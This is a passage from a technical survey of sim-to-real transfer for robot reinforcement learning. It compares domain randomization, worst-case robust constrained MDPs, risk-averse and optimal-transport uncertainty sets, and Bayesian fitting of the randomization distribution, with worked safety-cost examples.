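Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that training succeeds. Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient-based training finds the best controller with a fixed length of memory for a sample of linear systems, but only if the systems are similar enough and the initial controller already stabilizes all of them. The similarity condition favors narrow randomization ranges, though they think it may be stricter than necessary. Chen and colleagues also assume finitely many actions, while many robots have continuous ones. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole balanced on a cart,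 reports no known bound on the transfer loss under domain randomization without that assumption.

### Robot hands at OpenAI

The best-known practical evidence for wide ranges and memory comes from OpenAI. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. They scaled masses by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and surface friction by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. They also added delays, play in the motors and small random forces to imitate effects the simulator lacked. A trial on the real hand ended when it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets.

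Over ten real trials, the policy trained with all of this reached a median of 13 targets. The median fell to 2 without the randomized physics and to 0 without any randomization. Networks without memory, trained with full randomization, reached medians of 3 to 3.5. That comparison is less controlled, because the researchers ran those trials at different times and repairs often changed the hand.

Other results suggest that memory helped by identifying the system. Without randomization, networks with and without memory learned the simulated task equally well. With randomization, the memory network's internal state after five seconds was enough to predict correctly, in 80% of cases, whether the simulated block was larger or smaller than average. But randomization increased the simulated experience needed to reach the same performance from three years to about 100.

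OpenAI's next project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), replaced hand-picked ranges with automatic domain randomization. The algorithm starts from a single simulator calibrated to the real hand and widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Choose one parameter and fix it at the top or bottom of its current range. Draw all the others as usual.
2. Run the policy and store the result for that end of the range.
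3. Once there are enough results, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, widen the range at that end. If it is below a lower threshold, narrow it.
4. Keep training the policy on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

The researchers hypothesized that a network cannot memorize a separate solution for every simulator in a sufficiently diverse family, so it must learn to infer the dynamics as it acts. They tested policies from different stages on the block task, with ten real trials each. Breadth in the table is the average logarithm of the range widths, and the simulation test used the same hand-picked ranges for every policy.

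| Training ranges | Breadth | Mean targets in simulation | Mean targets on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-picked and large automatic ranges, because both policies trained for about 14 days with the same computing power. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average (geometric mean). The two policies did almost equally well in simulation, but the one trained on wider ranges reached about five times as many targets on the real hand. The two largest runs also had more training, so their results do not show the effect of wider ranges alone.

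The best policy completed a full Rubik's cube sequence in two of ten trials, while the policy with hand-picked ranges completed none. OpenAI also reran its 2018 block policy after changing the hand and the simulator, and the median number of targets reached fell from 13 to 2. Even a heavily randomized policy may therefore depend on one particular setup.

Automatic widening also has safety weaknesses. The ranges stop growing when the policy no longer performs well enough, so their final width is a poor measure of engineers' uncertainty about the real system. The performance test averages over all the other parameters, so a dangerous combination, such as a heavy object and a weak motor, could go undetected.

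### Legged robots, from 2018 to 2026

Results on legged robots give less support to the view that breadth alone is enough. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained controllers for the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. In each experiment they trained 100 controllers and ran the best three on the robot, three times each. Controllers trained in the standard simulator did poorly, with or without random pushes during training. The simulated motors were inaccurate, and the simulator had no delay between sensing and acting. Transfer worked only after the researchers corrected both.

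With those corrections, randomization and only four sensor readings as input, the robot covered more than three meters in all nine real runs and kept its balance for about six seconds each time. A controller that fell in a quarter of its runs would have a 7.5% chance of completing nine without a fall. The network had no memory, and the researchers based most ranges on measurements plus small safety margins. Their success is therefore better evidence for combining an accurate simulator with modest randomization than for the view that broad randomization is enough. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) goes further, finding that the usual randomization of dynamics often made a negligible difference to a four-legged robot's robustness. It recommends randomizing only the parameters that transfer is sensitive to.

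*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compared three policies for a walking robot in a facility that imitates lunar ground, with ten trials each. On an incline, the policy trained without randomization fell nine times. The policy trained with randomized friction fell in some trials and succeeded in others, while the one trained on varied slopes could cross the uneven terrain. All three did well in another test, so the benefit of randomization depended on whether training had varied the condition that mattered.

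Engineers often discover that condition on the real robot. *HuMBLE* (2026) added randomized terrain roughness to training after a Unitree G1 humanoid's ankles proved too stiff in the first real run of the final policy. The robot never trained in the real world, but a real test helped to choose the randomization distribution. *ZEST* (2026), which taught robots athletic movements, kept its randomization modest because too much variation can make policies overly conservative or aggressive.

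Another humanoid system, *Zero-HLM* (2026), succeeded in 69 of 100 real trials after training on 800 simulated demonstrations, while a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 23 of 100. This is a strong result for simulation, but it does not show how much randomization contributed. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) varied the width of the randomization ranges directly, but only for transfer between simulators. Across 18 tasks, randomization could help all three learning algorithms tested, but the effect depended on the task, the algorithm, the width of the ranges and the test conditions.

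The evidence on robot transfer is also thin in general. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers and found no independent replication. Only 15 of the claims came from experiments that both isolated what was transferred and reported the spread of results.

### From lost reward to safety cost

These robot experiments recorded targets, distances and falls, but none set a budget for a safety cost. The experiments by As and colleagues did set one, and their randomized policies exceeded it on the real Go1. Chen and colleagues' theorems do not guarantee that a policy stays within such a budget, because they bound only lost reward, and there seems to be no published version with a safety constraint. The closest result, also from As and colleagues, bounds the real cost by the average simulated cost plus a term for the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics, but they do not show that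 memory makes this term small.

Some of the theorems' assumptions are also doubtful where safety matters. For example, the real system must belong to the simulator family, but OpenAI's real robot hand had a screw hole that the simulator did not include, and the edge of an object sometimes got caught in it.

The finite-diameter assumption is a bigger problem, because it means assuming that no damage is irreversible. Chen and colleagues consider it natural for many robotics tasks, such as moving an arm to a new angle. But no sequence of actions will get a robot with a broken leg walking again, and Andrychowicz and colleagues name hardware breakage as one of their key challenges.

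Without a finite diameter, the loss can grow in proportion to H. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example in which a robot must choose one of M actions at the start. One action leads to a state that earns full reward forever, and all the others lead to permanent dead ends. The right action differs between simulators, and the robot gets no information before it chooses, so memory cannot help and no policy can do better on average than guessing. With ten simulators, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time.

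Even when the damage is reversible, identifying the dynamics may incur safety cost. The policy constructed in the proof repeatedly returns to the most informative state and action, whatever happens there. This is acceptable for reward, since a long episode leaves time to make up for a poor start. But the action that best distinguishes a wet floor from a dry one may also make the robot slip. Discounting also gives early mistakes more weight than later ones. For the Go1, violations in the first five steps, a tenth of a second, use 4.9 of a safety budget of 5.

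OpenAI's researchers saw signs of this problem on the real hand, though they did not quantify them. Their policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, presumably because it had not yet inferred the cube's dynamics. Drops also seemed more likely after the hand had been stuck on one face for a while. The researchers suspect that the network had by then lost information it needed to turn the whole cube.

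Even a policy that could identify every system instantly could still be unsafe under the averaged constraint. Suppose carpet and wet tile are equally likely, and the constraint limits the mean number of violations to 25 per episode. A policy with 25 violations on each floor meets the constraint. On wet tile, 25 more violations would let the robot walk faster and earn 100 more reward, while avoiding all violations on carpet would lose only 10. Moving the violations from carpet to tile keeps the mean at 25 and raises the average reward by 45. Training would therefore favor a policy that recognizes wet tile and commits 50 violations there, twice the limit, and better identification makes this easier.

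Chen and colleagues' proof fails in the same example. On wet tile, the policy earns more reward than the best policy that stays within budget there, so its loss relative to that safe policy is negative. This negative loss can offset a positive loss on another system, so a small average loss no longer limits the loss on each system.

Requiring the policy to stay within budget in every simulator would repair this step, because no permitted policy could outperform a simulator's best safe policy in that simulator. The bound of MK on lost reward would hold again, and the real system would be within budget if it belonged to the family. But the comparison policy would have to meet the same requirement, so it would need to identify the system without exceeding the budget in any simulator. If the actions that would identify the system are dangerous, such a policy may not exist.

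## The view that the constraint must hold in the worst case

Researchers in robust optimization require the policy to stay within budget in every model that the real system might match. They collect these models in an uncertainty set 𝒫 and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{p\in\mathcal P}J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sup_{p\in\mathcal P}C_p(\pi)\le d$$

Here inf and sup mean the lowest and highest values over the set. The problem is called a robust constrained MDP. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar proposed it in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020), partly for transfer from simulation to reality, where they thought domain randomization offered no guarantees.

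If the real system p* belongs to 𝒫, its expected cost is at most d. This bound does not depend on how often training drew a similar simulator, so adding easy simulators cannot weaken it. The policy in the ten-simulator example would violate the constraint on the two floors where its cost is highest.

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) also defines a version that applies the worst case only to the constraint and measures reward in the nominal model, the engineer's single best guess at the real system. The paper recommends this version where modelling errors affect safety much more than reward.

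The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of simulators. Russel and colleagues instead estimate a nominal model from data and include every model close to it. For each state and action, the next-state probabilities may differ from the estimates by a total of at most

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

where n is the number of recorded transitions from that state and action, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is a small probability. If the data come from the real system, that system lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. But the set shrinks slowly. With 100 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 transitions for each state and action, ψ is about 1.25, when the largest possible difference is 2. Reducing it to 0.125 takes 10,000 transitions for each pair.

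### The robust Bellman update for cost

Most of the theory assumes that the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular. Each state and action then has its own set 𝒫<sub>s,a</sub> of next-state distributions, and every combination of choices from these sets counts as a possible model. This lets an algorithm find the worst case one step at a time. Let Q<sub>c</sub>(s, a) be the worst-case expected cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The robust Bellman update is

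$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c(s,a)+\gamma\sup_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[V_c(s')\big],\qquad V_c(s')=\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

The update for reward uses inf instead of sup. Suppose the next state is either steady, with a future cost of 2 and probability 0.9, or a stumble, with a future cost of 40 and probability 0.1. The nominal mean future cost is 5.8. If a total variation set allows 0.1 of the probability to move to any other next state, the worst case moves it from steady to the stumble, and the mean rises to 9.6.

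Repeated updates converge to a single answer. If two estimates of V<sub>c</sub> differ by at most Δ everywhere, their means under any one p differ by at most Δ, and so do their worst-case means. The update multiplies these means by γ, so the new estimates differ by at most γΔ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds of updates reduce the error to 1% of its initial size.

Small allowances at each step can add up to a large cost over an episode. Suppose an upright robot falls with probability q at each step, and a fallen robot violates the limit at every step from then on, which costs 100 in total. Its expected cost is

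$$V=\frac{100\,\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

For q = 0.0005 the cost is about 4.7, just within the Go1's budget of 5. If the set allows the probability of moving to the fallen state to increase by 0.001 at every step, the worst-case cost rises to 12.9. With an allowance of 0.01, even a policy that never falls in the nominal model has a worst-case cost of almost 50. No policy can meet the budget unless the allowance is below about 0.0005.

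### Fixed models and changing ones

Domain randomization draws one set of simulator parameters ξ for a whole episode, but a rectangular uncertainty set allows ξ to change at every state and action. Suppose a robot takes two steps and trips only if friction is low on the first step and high on the second, because its foot slides and then catches. No simulator with constant friction produces this fall. A rectangular set built from the same two friction values contains a model with low friction in the first state and high friction in the second, so the robust update, which assumes the worst case, treats the fall as certain.

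The rectangular bound is still valid for a system with constant friction, but it can be far too high. Memory is also of little use against the adversary, because earlier slips reveal nothing about its next choice. Whether the adversary is too powerful depends on the parameter. A robot's mass rarely changes during a walk, but friction changes when the robot steps from wet tile onto carpet.

### Different worst cases for reward and cost

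The search for a good policy has to account for reward as well as worst-case cost, and the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost. For example, thick carpet might slow the robot most, while wet tile might cause the most violations.

In an ordinary constrained MDP, the multiplier λ combines the two goals into one reward, r − λc. The robust version has to maximize

$$J_{p_1}(\pi)-\lambda\,C_{p_2}(\pi)$$

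where p₁ is the worst model for reward and p₂ the worst for cost. Both can change with the policy. No single MDP describes this sum, so the usual proof that a suitable λ leads to the best policy no longer applies.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient methods can get stuck on this problem even when the right λ is known. In its example with two models, a change that improves the objective in one model worsens the constraint in the other, and the two gradients cancel. No small change improves the policy, although a different policy is better by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.99, that is about 18.6 when total cost ranges from 0 to 100.

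Russel and colleagues avoid the conflict by using one model for reward and cost. They argue that in reality the two come from the same trajectory, and they let the engineer choose whether the model is the worst case for reward or for cost. But if the engineer chooses reward, training does not check whether the policy stays within budget on wet tile. They tested the method on inventory management, which involves no robots or simulators.

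Bossens (2023) criticizes this choice in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* and instead takes the worst case of the combined score J − λ(C − d). In one version, an adversary starts from the nominal model and gradually makes it harder, so that the policy does not face the worst case from the start.

An adversary that picks the simulator with the lowest combined score can still miss a violation. Suppose a policy has a reward of 100 and a cost of 8 on wet tile, and a reward of 60 and a cost of 4 on carpet. With a budget of 5 and λ = 5, the scores are 85 on tile and 65 on carpet, so the adversary picks carpet. The policy is within budget there, so the multiplier update lowers λ even though the policy exceeds the budget on tile.

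The R3C method of Mankowitz and colleagues keeps the two worst cases apart:

1. The policy acts in the nominal simulator. From the same state and action, three altered simulators each produce an alternative next state.
2. The reward estimate uses the next state with the lowest future reward, and the cost estimate uses the one with the highest future cost.
3. The algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier λ as in ordinary constrained training, but with these worst-case estimates.

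Mankowitz and colleagues prove that both estimates converge for a fixed policy and a fixed λ, but not that the policy updates find the best policy, or even one that meets the constraint. The altered simulators also run for only one step at a time, so training never follows a whole episode on a slippery floor. A fall that develops over many steps may pass through states that the nominal simulator never reaches, where the estimates are unreliable.

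In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) consider both earlier methods heuristic because their policy updates come from non-robust training and are not guaranteed to improve a worst-case score. Their method, RCPO, makes each update in two stages. It first finds the worst model for reward and improves the policy slightly in that model. It then finds the worst model for the constraint and moves to a nearby policy that satisfies a local approximation of the constraint in that model.

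They also bound the possible violation after each update. The bound shrinks with the square root of the permitted policy change, but it is too loose to certify a robot as safe. With γ = 0.99, four actions and a permitted change of 0.001, it allows a violation of more than 130,000, although the discounted total can never exceed 100. Their bound on reward limits how far the worst-case reward can fall in one update, but does not guarantee that it rises.

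### The epigraph method and its withdrawn guarantee

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proposed a way to avoid adding conflicting gradients. Their epigraph method turns the search for the highest reward into a series of yes-or-no questions. In terms of reward, it works as follows:

1. Choose a target b for the worst-case reward.
2. Calculate the policy's reward shortfall, which is b minus its worst-case reward, and its cost excess, which is its worst-case cost minus d.
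3. Adjust the policy to reduce whichever of the two is larger, using the worst model for that quantity. Repeat until the larger one stops falling.
4. If neither is above zero, the target is achievable, so raise b. Otherwise lower it. Halve the remaining interval each time.

The paper presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP, but it now opens with an erratum that withdraws the main guarantee. Halving the interval is still a valid way to find the best target, but step 3 can get stuck. In tests on small random problems with five constraints, the method quickly found policies that met them all, while the multiplier methods failed in some settings.

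*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with only two models and three states. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it raises the cost in at least one model. Another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1, but a method that makes small improvements never reaches it. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also constructs a problem in which a local search gets stuck at a worse policy.

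The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues proves that finding a nearly optimal policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such a list is the robust counterpart of domain randomization, because the model stays fixed for the whole episode. With a rectangular set and many constraints, even deciding whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard. The proof of this second result encodes a logic puzzle with one constraint per clause, so it does not cover problems with a single safety budget.

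These results concern finding a policy. Checking one against a finite list of models is much easier, because an engineer can estimate its cost in each model separately. A policy found by a method without guarantees can therefore still pass a reliable check. If it fails, another policy may still be safe.

Later algorithms restrict or change the problem. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) adds the remaining budget to the state, because the right action can depend on how much cost the policy has already incurred. The algorithm can then work backwards from the end of the episode and solve a small linear program at each state, though the extra variable multiplies the number of states. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) addresses systems that run indefinitely, and measures long-run average cost instead of a discounted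 total.

### A risk measure at every step

Queeney and Benosman take a middle position between the average and the worst case. Their framework, risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), keeps a probability distribution over models but gives more weight to the costly ones. The distribution is rectangular too, with a separate μ<sub>s,a</sub> for each state and action. The cost update becomes

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{p\sim\mu_{s,a}}\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[V_c(s')\big]\Big)$$

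The risk measure ρ sorts the sampled models by cost and takes a weighted average of their costs, with the largest weights on the highest costs. CVaR is one such measure. In their main experiments, Queeney and Benosman use a smoother one, the Wang transform. With five sampled models and their settings, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from highest cost to lowest. If the five future costs are 20, 10, 5, 5 and 0, the risk measure is about 12.8, compared with a mean of 8 and a worst case of 20.

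Their main theorem states that this problem is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi\;\inf_{\beta\in\mathcal U^+}\mathbb E_{p\sim\beta}\big[J_p(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sup_{\beta\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_{p\sim\beta}\big[C_p(\pi)\big]\le d$$

The ambiguity sets 𝒰⁺ and 𝒰 contain distributions over models. Each distribution has the form β<sub>s,a</sub> = w<sub>s,a</sub>μ<sub>s,a</sub>, where the weights w are non-negative and have a mean of 1 under μ. The choice of risk measure determines which weights are allowed.

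The theorem holds because ρ is a coherent risk measure. Any such measure equals the highest mean cost over a set of reweighted distributions. For CVaR, the set contains the distributions whose density ratio is at most κ. Replacing ρ by that highest mean turns the risk-averse update into a distributionally robust Bellman update. The two updates therefore have the same fixed point, so they assign the same reward and cost to every policy. In practice the algorithm only has to sort a few samples, without searching for the worst distribution.

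Reweighting at every step is stricter than reweighting whole episodes. Suppose a fall requires two bad draws in a row, each with probability 0.1, so the fall has probability 0.01. CVaR applied at each step with κ = 5 can raise the probability of each bad draw to 0.5, so the fall counts as if it had probability 0.25, which is 25 times the original. CVaR over whole episodes with the same κ could multiply the fall's probability by at most 5.

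Reweighting cannot add a model that μ leaves out, because any weight times zero is zero. Queeney and Benosman create their sampled models by taking a movement from one training simulator and scaling each coordinate by a random factor, between 0.8 and 1.2 in their experiments. If that simulator is deterministic and a foot slides 1 cm in it, the samples contain slides of 0.8 to 1.2 cm, so a real slide of 3 cm lies outside the ambiguity set under every risk measure. They acknowledge that the safety of their method depends on the user's choice of both μ and ρ.

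### Moving probability to new outcomes

An uncertainty set based on optimal transport can include the 3 cm slide. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, measure how far probability has to move to turn the nominal next-state distribution p̂<sub>s,a</sub> into another one. If ℓ(ŝ′, s′) is the price of moving one unit of probability from ŝ′ to s′, the set is

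$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\Big\{p:\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E_{(\hat s',s')\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\hat s',s')\big]\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

where ν ranges over all plans for turning p̂<sub>s,a</sub> into p. With distance as the price, a simulator in which the foot always slides 1 cm and a real floor on which it always slides 3 cm are 2 cm apart. The set includes the real floor if ε is at least 2 cm, even though the two distributions have no outcome in common.

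Searching over all such distributions would be difficult, but Queeney and colleagues prove that the algorithm only needs to shift the simulator's next states. Under mild conditions, the worst-case cost update is

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p_{s,a}}\big[V_c(g(\hat s'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\hat s'\sim\hat p_{s,a}}\big[\ell(\hat s',g(\hat s'))\big]\le\varepsilon$$

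The function g maps each simulated next state to a shifted one. A function is enough because some optimal plan sends all of an outcome's probability to a single destination. In the implementation, one neural network learns shifts that lower reward and another learns shifts that raise cost. The algorithm uses the shifted states only in its updates, so the policy never has to act in a deliberately worsened simulator.

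How the set measures a shift in probability also affects how cautious it is. In a total variation set, moving probability from standing to lying on the floor counts no more than moving it to a slightly different stance, which is why an allowance of 0.01 ruled out every policy in the falling example. Queeney and colleagues instead use the squared percentage change in movement, with an average change of 2%, so ε = 0.02² = 0.0004. In a state with one coordinate, moving 100 times as far as in the simulator counts as 99² = 9,801, so at most about four parts in 100 million of the probability can move that far, while small errors use little of the allowance.

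| Set | What the adversary can change | Outcomes absent from the simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list of simulators | Which one applies for the whole episode | Excluded |
| Total variation set | A fixed share of probability at each step | Included, however distant |
| RAMU's ambiguity set | The weights of the sampled models at each step | Excluded |
| Optimal-transport set | Where the next state lies at each step | Included, at a price that can grow with distance |

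The implementation covers a narrower set of shifts than the theory. Its shifts multiply the simulated movement, so they cannot move a joint that stays still in the simulator. Its 2% limit also applies to the average over recorded transitions, so some states may receive shifts much smaller than 2%.

### The charge of excessive caution

A policy trained for the worst model may be slow or overly cautious on the real system. Mankowitz and colleagues trained worst-case policies for a simulated walking robot with different thigh lengths. The policies kept costs well below the limit even on thigh lengths not used in training, and the researchers concluded that they may be overly conservative.

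Defenders can answer that an owner has only one robot to protect, and that much of the excess caution comes from the choice of uncertainty set. A better set can exclude adversaries that are often unrealistic, such as one that switches friction at every step or throws the robot to the floor in a fiftieth of a second. Several researchers have therefore proposed weaker forms of rectangularity. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action. In an r-rectangular set, it chooses a limited number of factors that all states share, so one change in friction can affect every state together. Algorithms can still solve problems with either kind of set efficiently if there are no constraints.

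Engineers can also lose less reward by applying the worst case only to the constraint, or by using a risk measure. Queeney and Benosman describe RAMU as less conservative than training against an adversary. In simulated tests, both RAMU and the optimal-transport method stayed within budget more often than ordinary safe training and earned slightly more reward on average, because the test conditions differed from the training simulator.

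If one model in the set exceeds the budget under every policy, the robust problem has no solution. Defenders of the worst-case constraint can find this informative, because the engineer then has to remove the model for a stated reason, raise the budget or change the robot.

None of these replies determines how large the set should be. The formula used by Russel and colleagues requires many measurements of the real system and a manageable number of states. No comparable formula exists for a list of simulators, and Mankowitz and colleagues note that practitioners commonly choose the list by hand, using their knowledge of the machine.

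## The view that the randomization distribution is a belief to be updated

A Bayesian would treat the randomization distribution μ as a prior, a statement of how plausible each ξ is before anyone has measured the robot. Measurements would then decide which models the engineer still has to worry about. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, call μ a prior and the policy with the best average reward under it the "optimal Bayes policy".

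Few engineers choose μ to match their beliefs about the real system. Drawing friction uniformly from 0.4 to 1.1 would mean believing that a floor with friction 0.45 is exactly as likely as one with 1.05. The guarantees below hold only if μ matches what the engineer believes.

### One robot or a fleet

If μ describes what an engineer believes about the real system before deployment, the averaged constraint limits the cost they should expect on that system. In the ten-simulator example, the expected cost is 25 violations per episode, which equals the budget.

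That average is useful to a manufacturer with 1,000 robots spread evenly over the ten floors. If every robot runs one episode, the manufacturer can expect 25,000 violations in total, and can plan repairs from that number if each violation causes the same small amount of wear. The owner of a single robot has an 80% chance of having one of the eight easy floors, where the policy averages 10 violations per episode, a 10% chance of the ninth floor, where it averages 40, and a 10% chance of wet tile, where it averages 130. The robot's average stays at the level for its floor, and no floor has an average of 25.

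Even for a fleet, the argument holds only if the robots differ from each other. If the unknown quantity is the delay in a motor model that all 1,000 robots use, they all have the same ξ, and a larger fleet does not average out the error. With the same ten costs, the total is then 10,000 with probability 0.8 and 130,000 with probability 0.1.

### Limiting the probability of an unsafe system

The single owner may prefer to limit the probability of having an unsafe robot:

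$$\mathbb P_{\xi\sim\mu}\big(C(\xi)>d\big)\le\alpha$$

In the example, C is within budget with probability 0.8, so the policy passes for α = 0.2 and fails for α = 0.1. This constraint doesn't limit the chance of a violation during an episode, because C(ξ) is already an average over episodes. The probability describes the engineer's uncertainty about which system the robot is.

This constraint does not depend on how far the cost exceeds the budget. If the cost on wet tile rose from 130 to 1,000, the probability of exceeding the budget would still be 0.2, but a policy that cost 26 on all ten floors would exceed it with certainty. A limit on CVaR accounts for both the probability and the size of the excess. If CVaR over the worst fraction α is at most d, the probability of exceeding d is at most α, because otherwise every case in that worst fraction would cost more than d, and so would their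 average.

Training on the probability directly is also awkward. Reducing the cost on wet tile from 130 to 120 leaves the probability unchanged, so a gradient method gets no signal to keep reducing it. The engineer needs many episodes per simulator, since a single bad episode does not show that the expected cost is too high.

### From measurements to a posterior

Suppose the robot records n transitions from a state s<sub>i</sub> and action a<sub>i</sub> to a next state s′<sub>i</sub>. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each simulator by the probability it gives to these data:

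$$\mu(\xi\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;\mu(\xi)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)$$

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the posterior.

Suppose a foot slips with probability 0.05 per step on the eight easy floors, 0.2 on the ninth and 0.5 on wet tile. The robot takes ten steps, and the engineer updates the belief without changing the policy.

| Observation | Eight easy floors together | Ninth floor | Wet tile | Mean cost | Probability of exceeding the budget |
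|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.20 |
| No slips in ten steps | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.0002 | 10.7 | 0.022 |
| Three slips in ten steps | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 60 | 0.79 |

The engineer can now use the posterior as the new randomization distribution and train again. After three slips, half of the training episodes would take place on the ninth floor.

Another option is to build a Bayesian uncertainty set, which contains simulators with a combined posterior probability of, say, 95%. If the policy stays within budget in all of them, its posterior probability of being safe is at least 0.95. After ten steps without a slip, the eight easy floors are enough to form such a set, and the policy passes. After three slips, any 95% set must include both the ninth floor and wet tile, and the policy fails.

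Ten steps can have this much effect because the example has only ten candidates. Russel and colleagues' formula needed thousands of transitions for each state and action because it did not assume that a few physical parameters govern the robot everywhere. The Bayesian method needs less data, but it depends on the simulator family being right.

Measuring the robot lowers the expected cost only if the engineer acts on the result, for example by switching to a slower gait after three slips. If the policy stays the same, its posterior mean cost, averaged over the possible results of the ten steps, is still 25.

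### Early methods for fitting the distribution

Between 2018 and 2022, several groups used real data to choose μ, but only one of the four best-known methods computes a posterior over ξ. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) introduced SimOpt, which trains a policy, runs it on the real robot and compares the real trajectory with simulated ones. SimOpt then shifts μ towards simulators that match better, limiting how far μ can move in each round. The resulting distribution has a small average mismatch, but it isn't a posterior over ξ.

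*BayesSim* (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) computes an approximate posterior over the simulator's parameters. It draws many parameter values, simulates a trajectory for each, and trains a network to predict the parameters from the trajectory. Given a real trajectory, the network returns a distribution over the real parameters, even if nobody can write down the simulator's likelihood. This distribution is a mixture of normal distributions, so it can represent two separate explanations of the same data. Policies trained on the posterior were significantly more robust than policies trained on the uniform prior.

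The "Bayesian" in Bayesian Domain Randomization (BayRn) refers to its search method. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), the algorithm builds a probabilistic model of how a policy's return depends on the settings of the training distribution, then uses that model to choose which settings to try next. The model represents uncertainty about the return rather than about physical parameters such as friction or mass.

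*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) fits a distribution to recorded data by maximum likelihood, which also does not give a posterior. It puts the simulator into a recorded real state, replays the real actions with many sampled values of ξ, and fits a normal distribution to the simulated next states. It then adjusts the mean and spread of each parameter until the real next states are as likely as possible. The data can come from a human guiding the robot by hand, so no half-trained policy has to run on the hardware. But the recordings must contain the relevant physics. For example, recordings of an object that never moves cannot be used to estimate its friction.

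### What offline fitting guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues supplied the theory for methods like DROPO in a paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They call the approach offline domain randomization. It chooses the mean and covariance φ of a normal distribution p<sub>φ</sub> over ξ to maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[\hat p_\xi(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\big]$$

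The expectation is taken separately for every transition, as if the robot received new parameters at each step. This differs from the Bayesian calculation for one fixed robot, which multiplies the transition probabilities for each ξ before averaging, and the difference matters when no simulator is right.

The theorems assume that the transitions are independent samples from the real system, and that the real system is one of the simulators, with parameters ξ*. They also need these conditions:

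1. The probability of each next state is bounded and changes continuously with ξ.
2. The search covers a closed and bounded range of means and covariances.
3. Every recorded transition has at least some fixed positive probability under every candidate distribution. This excludes a deterministic simulator unless the engineer adds noise, as DROPO does.
4. The only candidate that reproduces the real transition probabilities exactly is the one with all its probability on ξ*. This is called identifiability.

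Under these conditions the estimate is weakly consistent, meaning that as the dataset grows, the probability that the fitted mean is far from ξ* or the fitted spread is far from zero goes to zero. The proof first shows that the expected log-likelihood is highest when the simulated next-state distribution equals the real one, which by identifiability happens only at ξ*. It then shows that with enough data, the measured log-likelihood is close to the expected one for all candidates at once.

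Strong consistency means that, with probability 1, the estimate converges to ξ* as a single dataset grows. It also requires the log-likelihood of any transition to change at a bounded rate with φ. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this condition is realistic even for robots that make hard contact with the ground, because slightly different masses or friction values usually change the transition probabilities only slightly.

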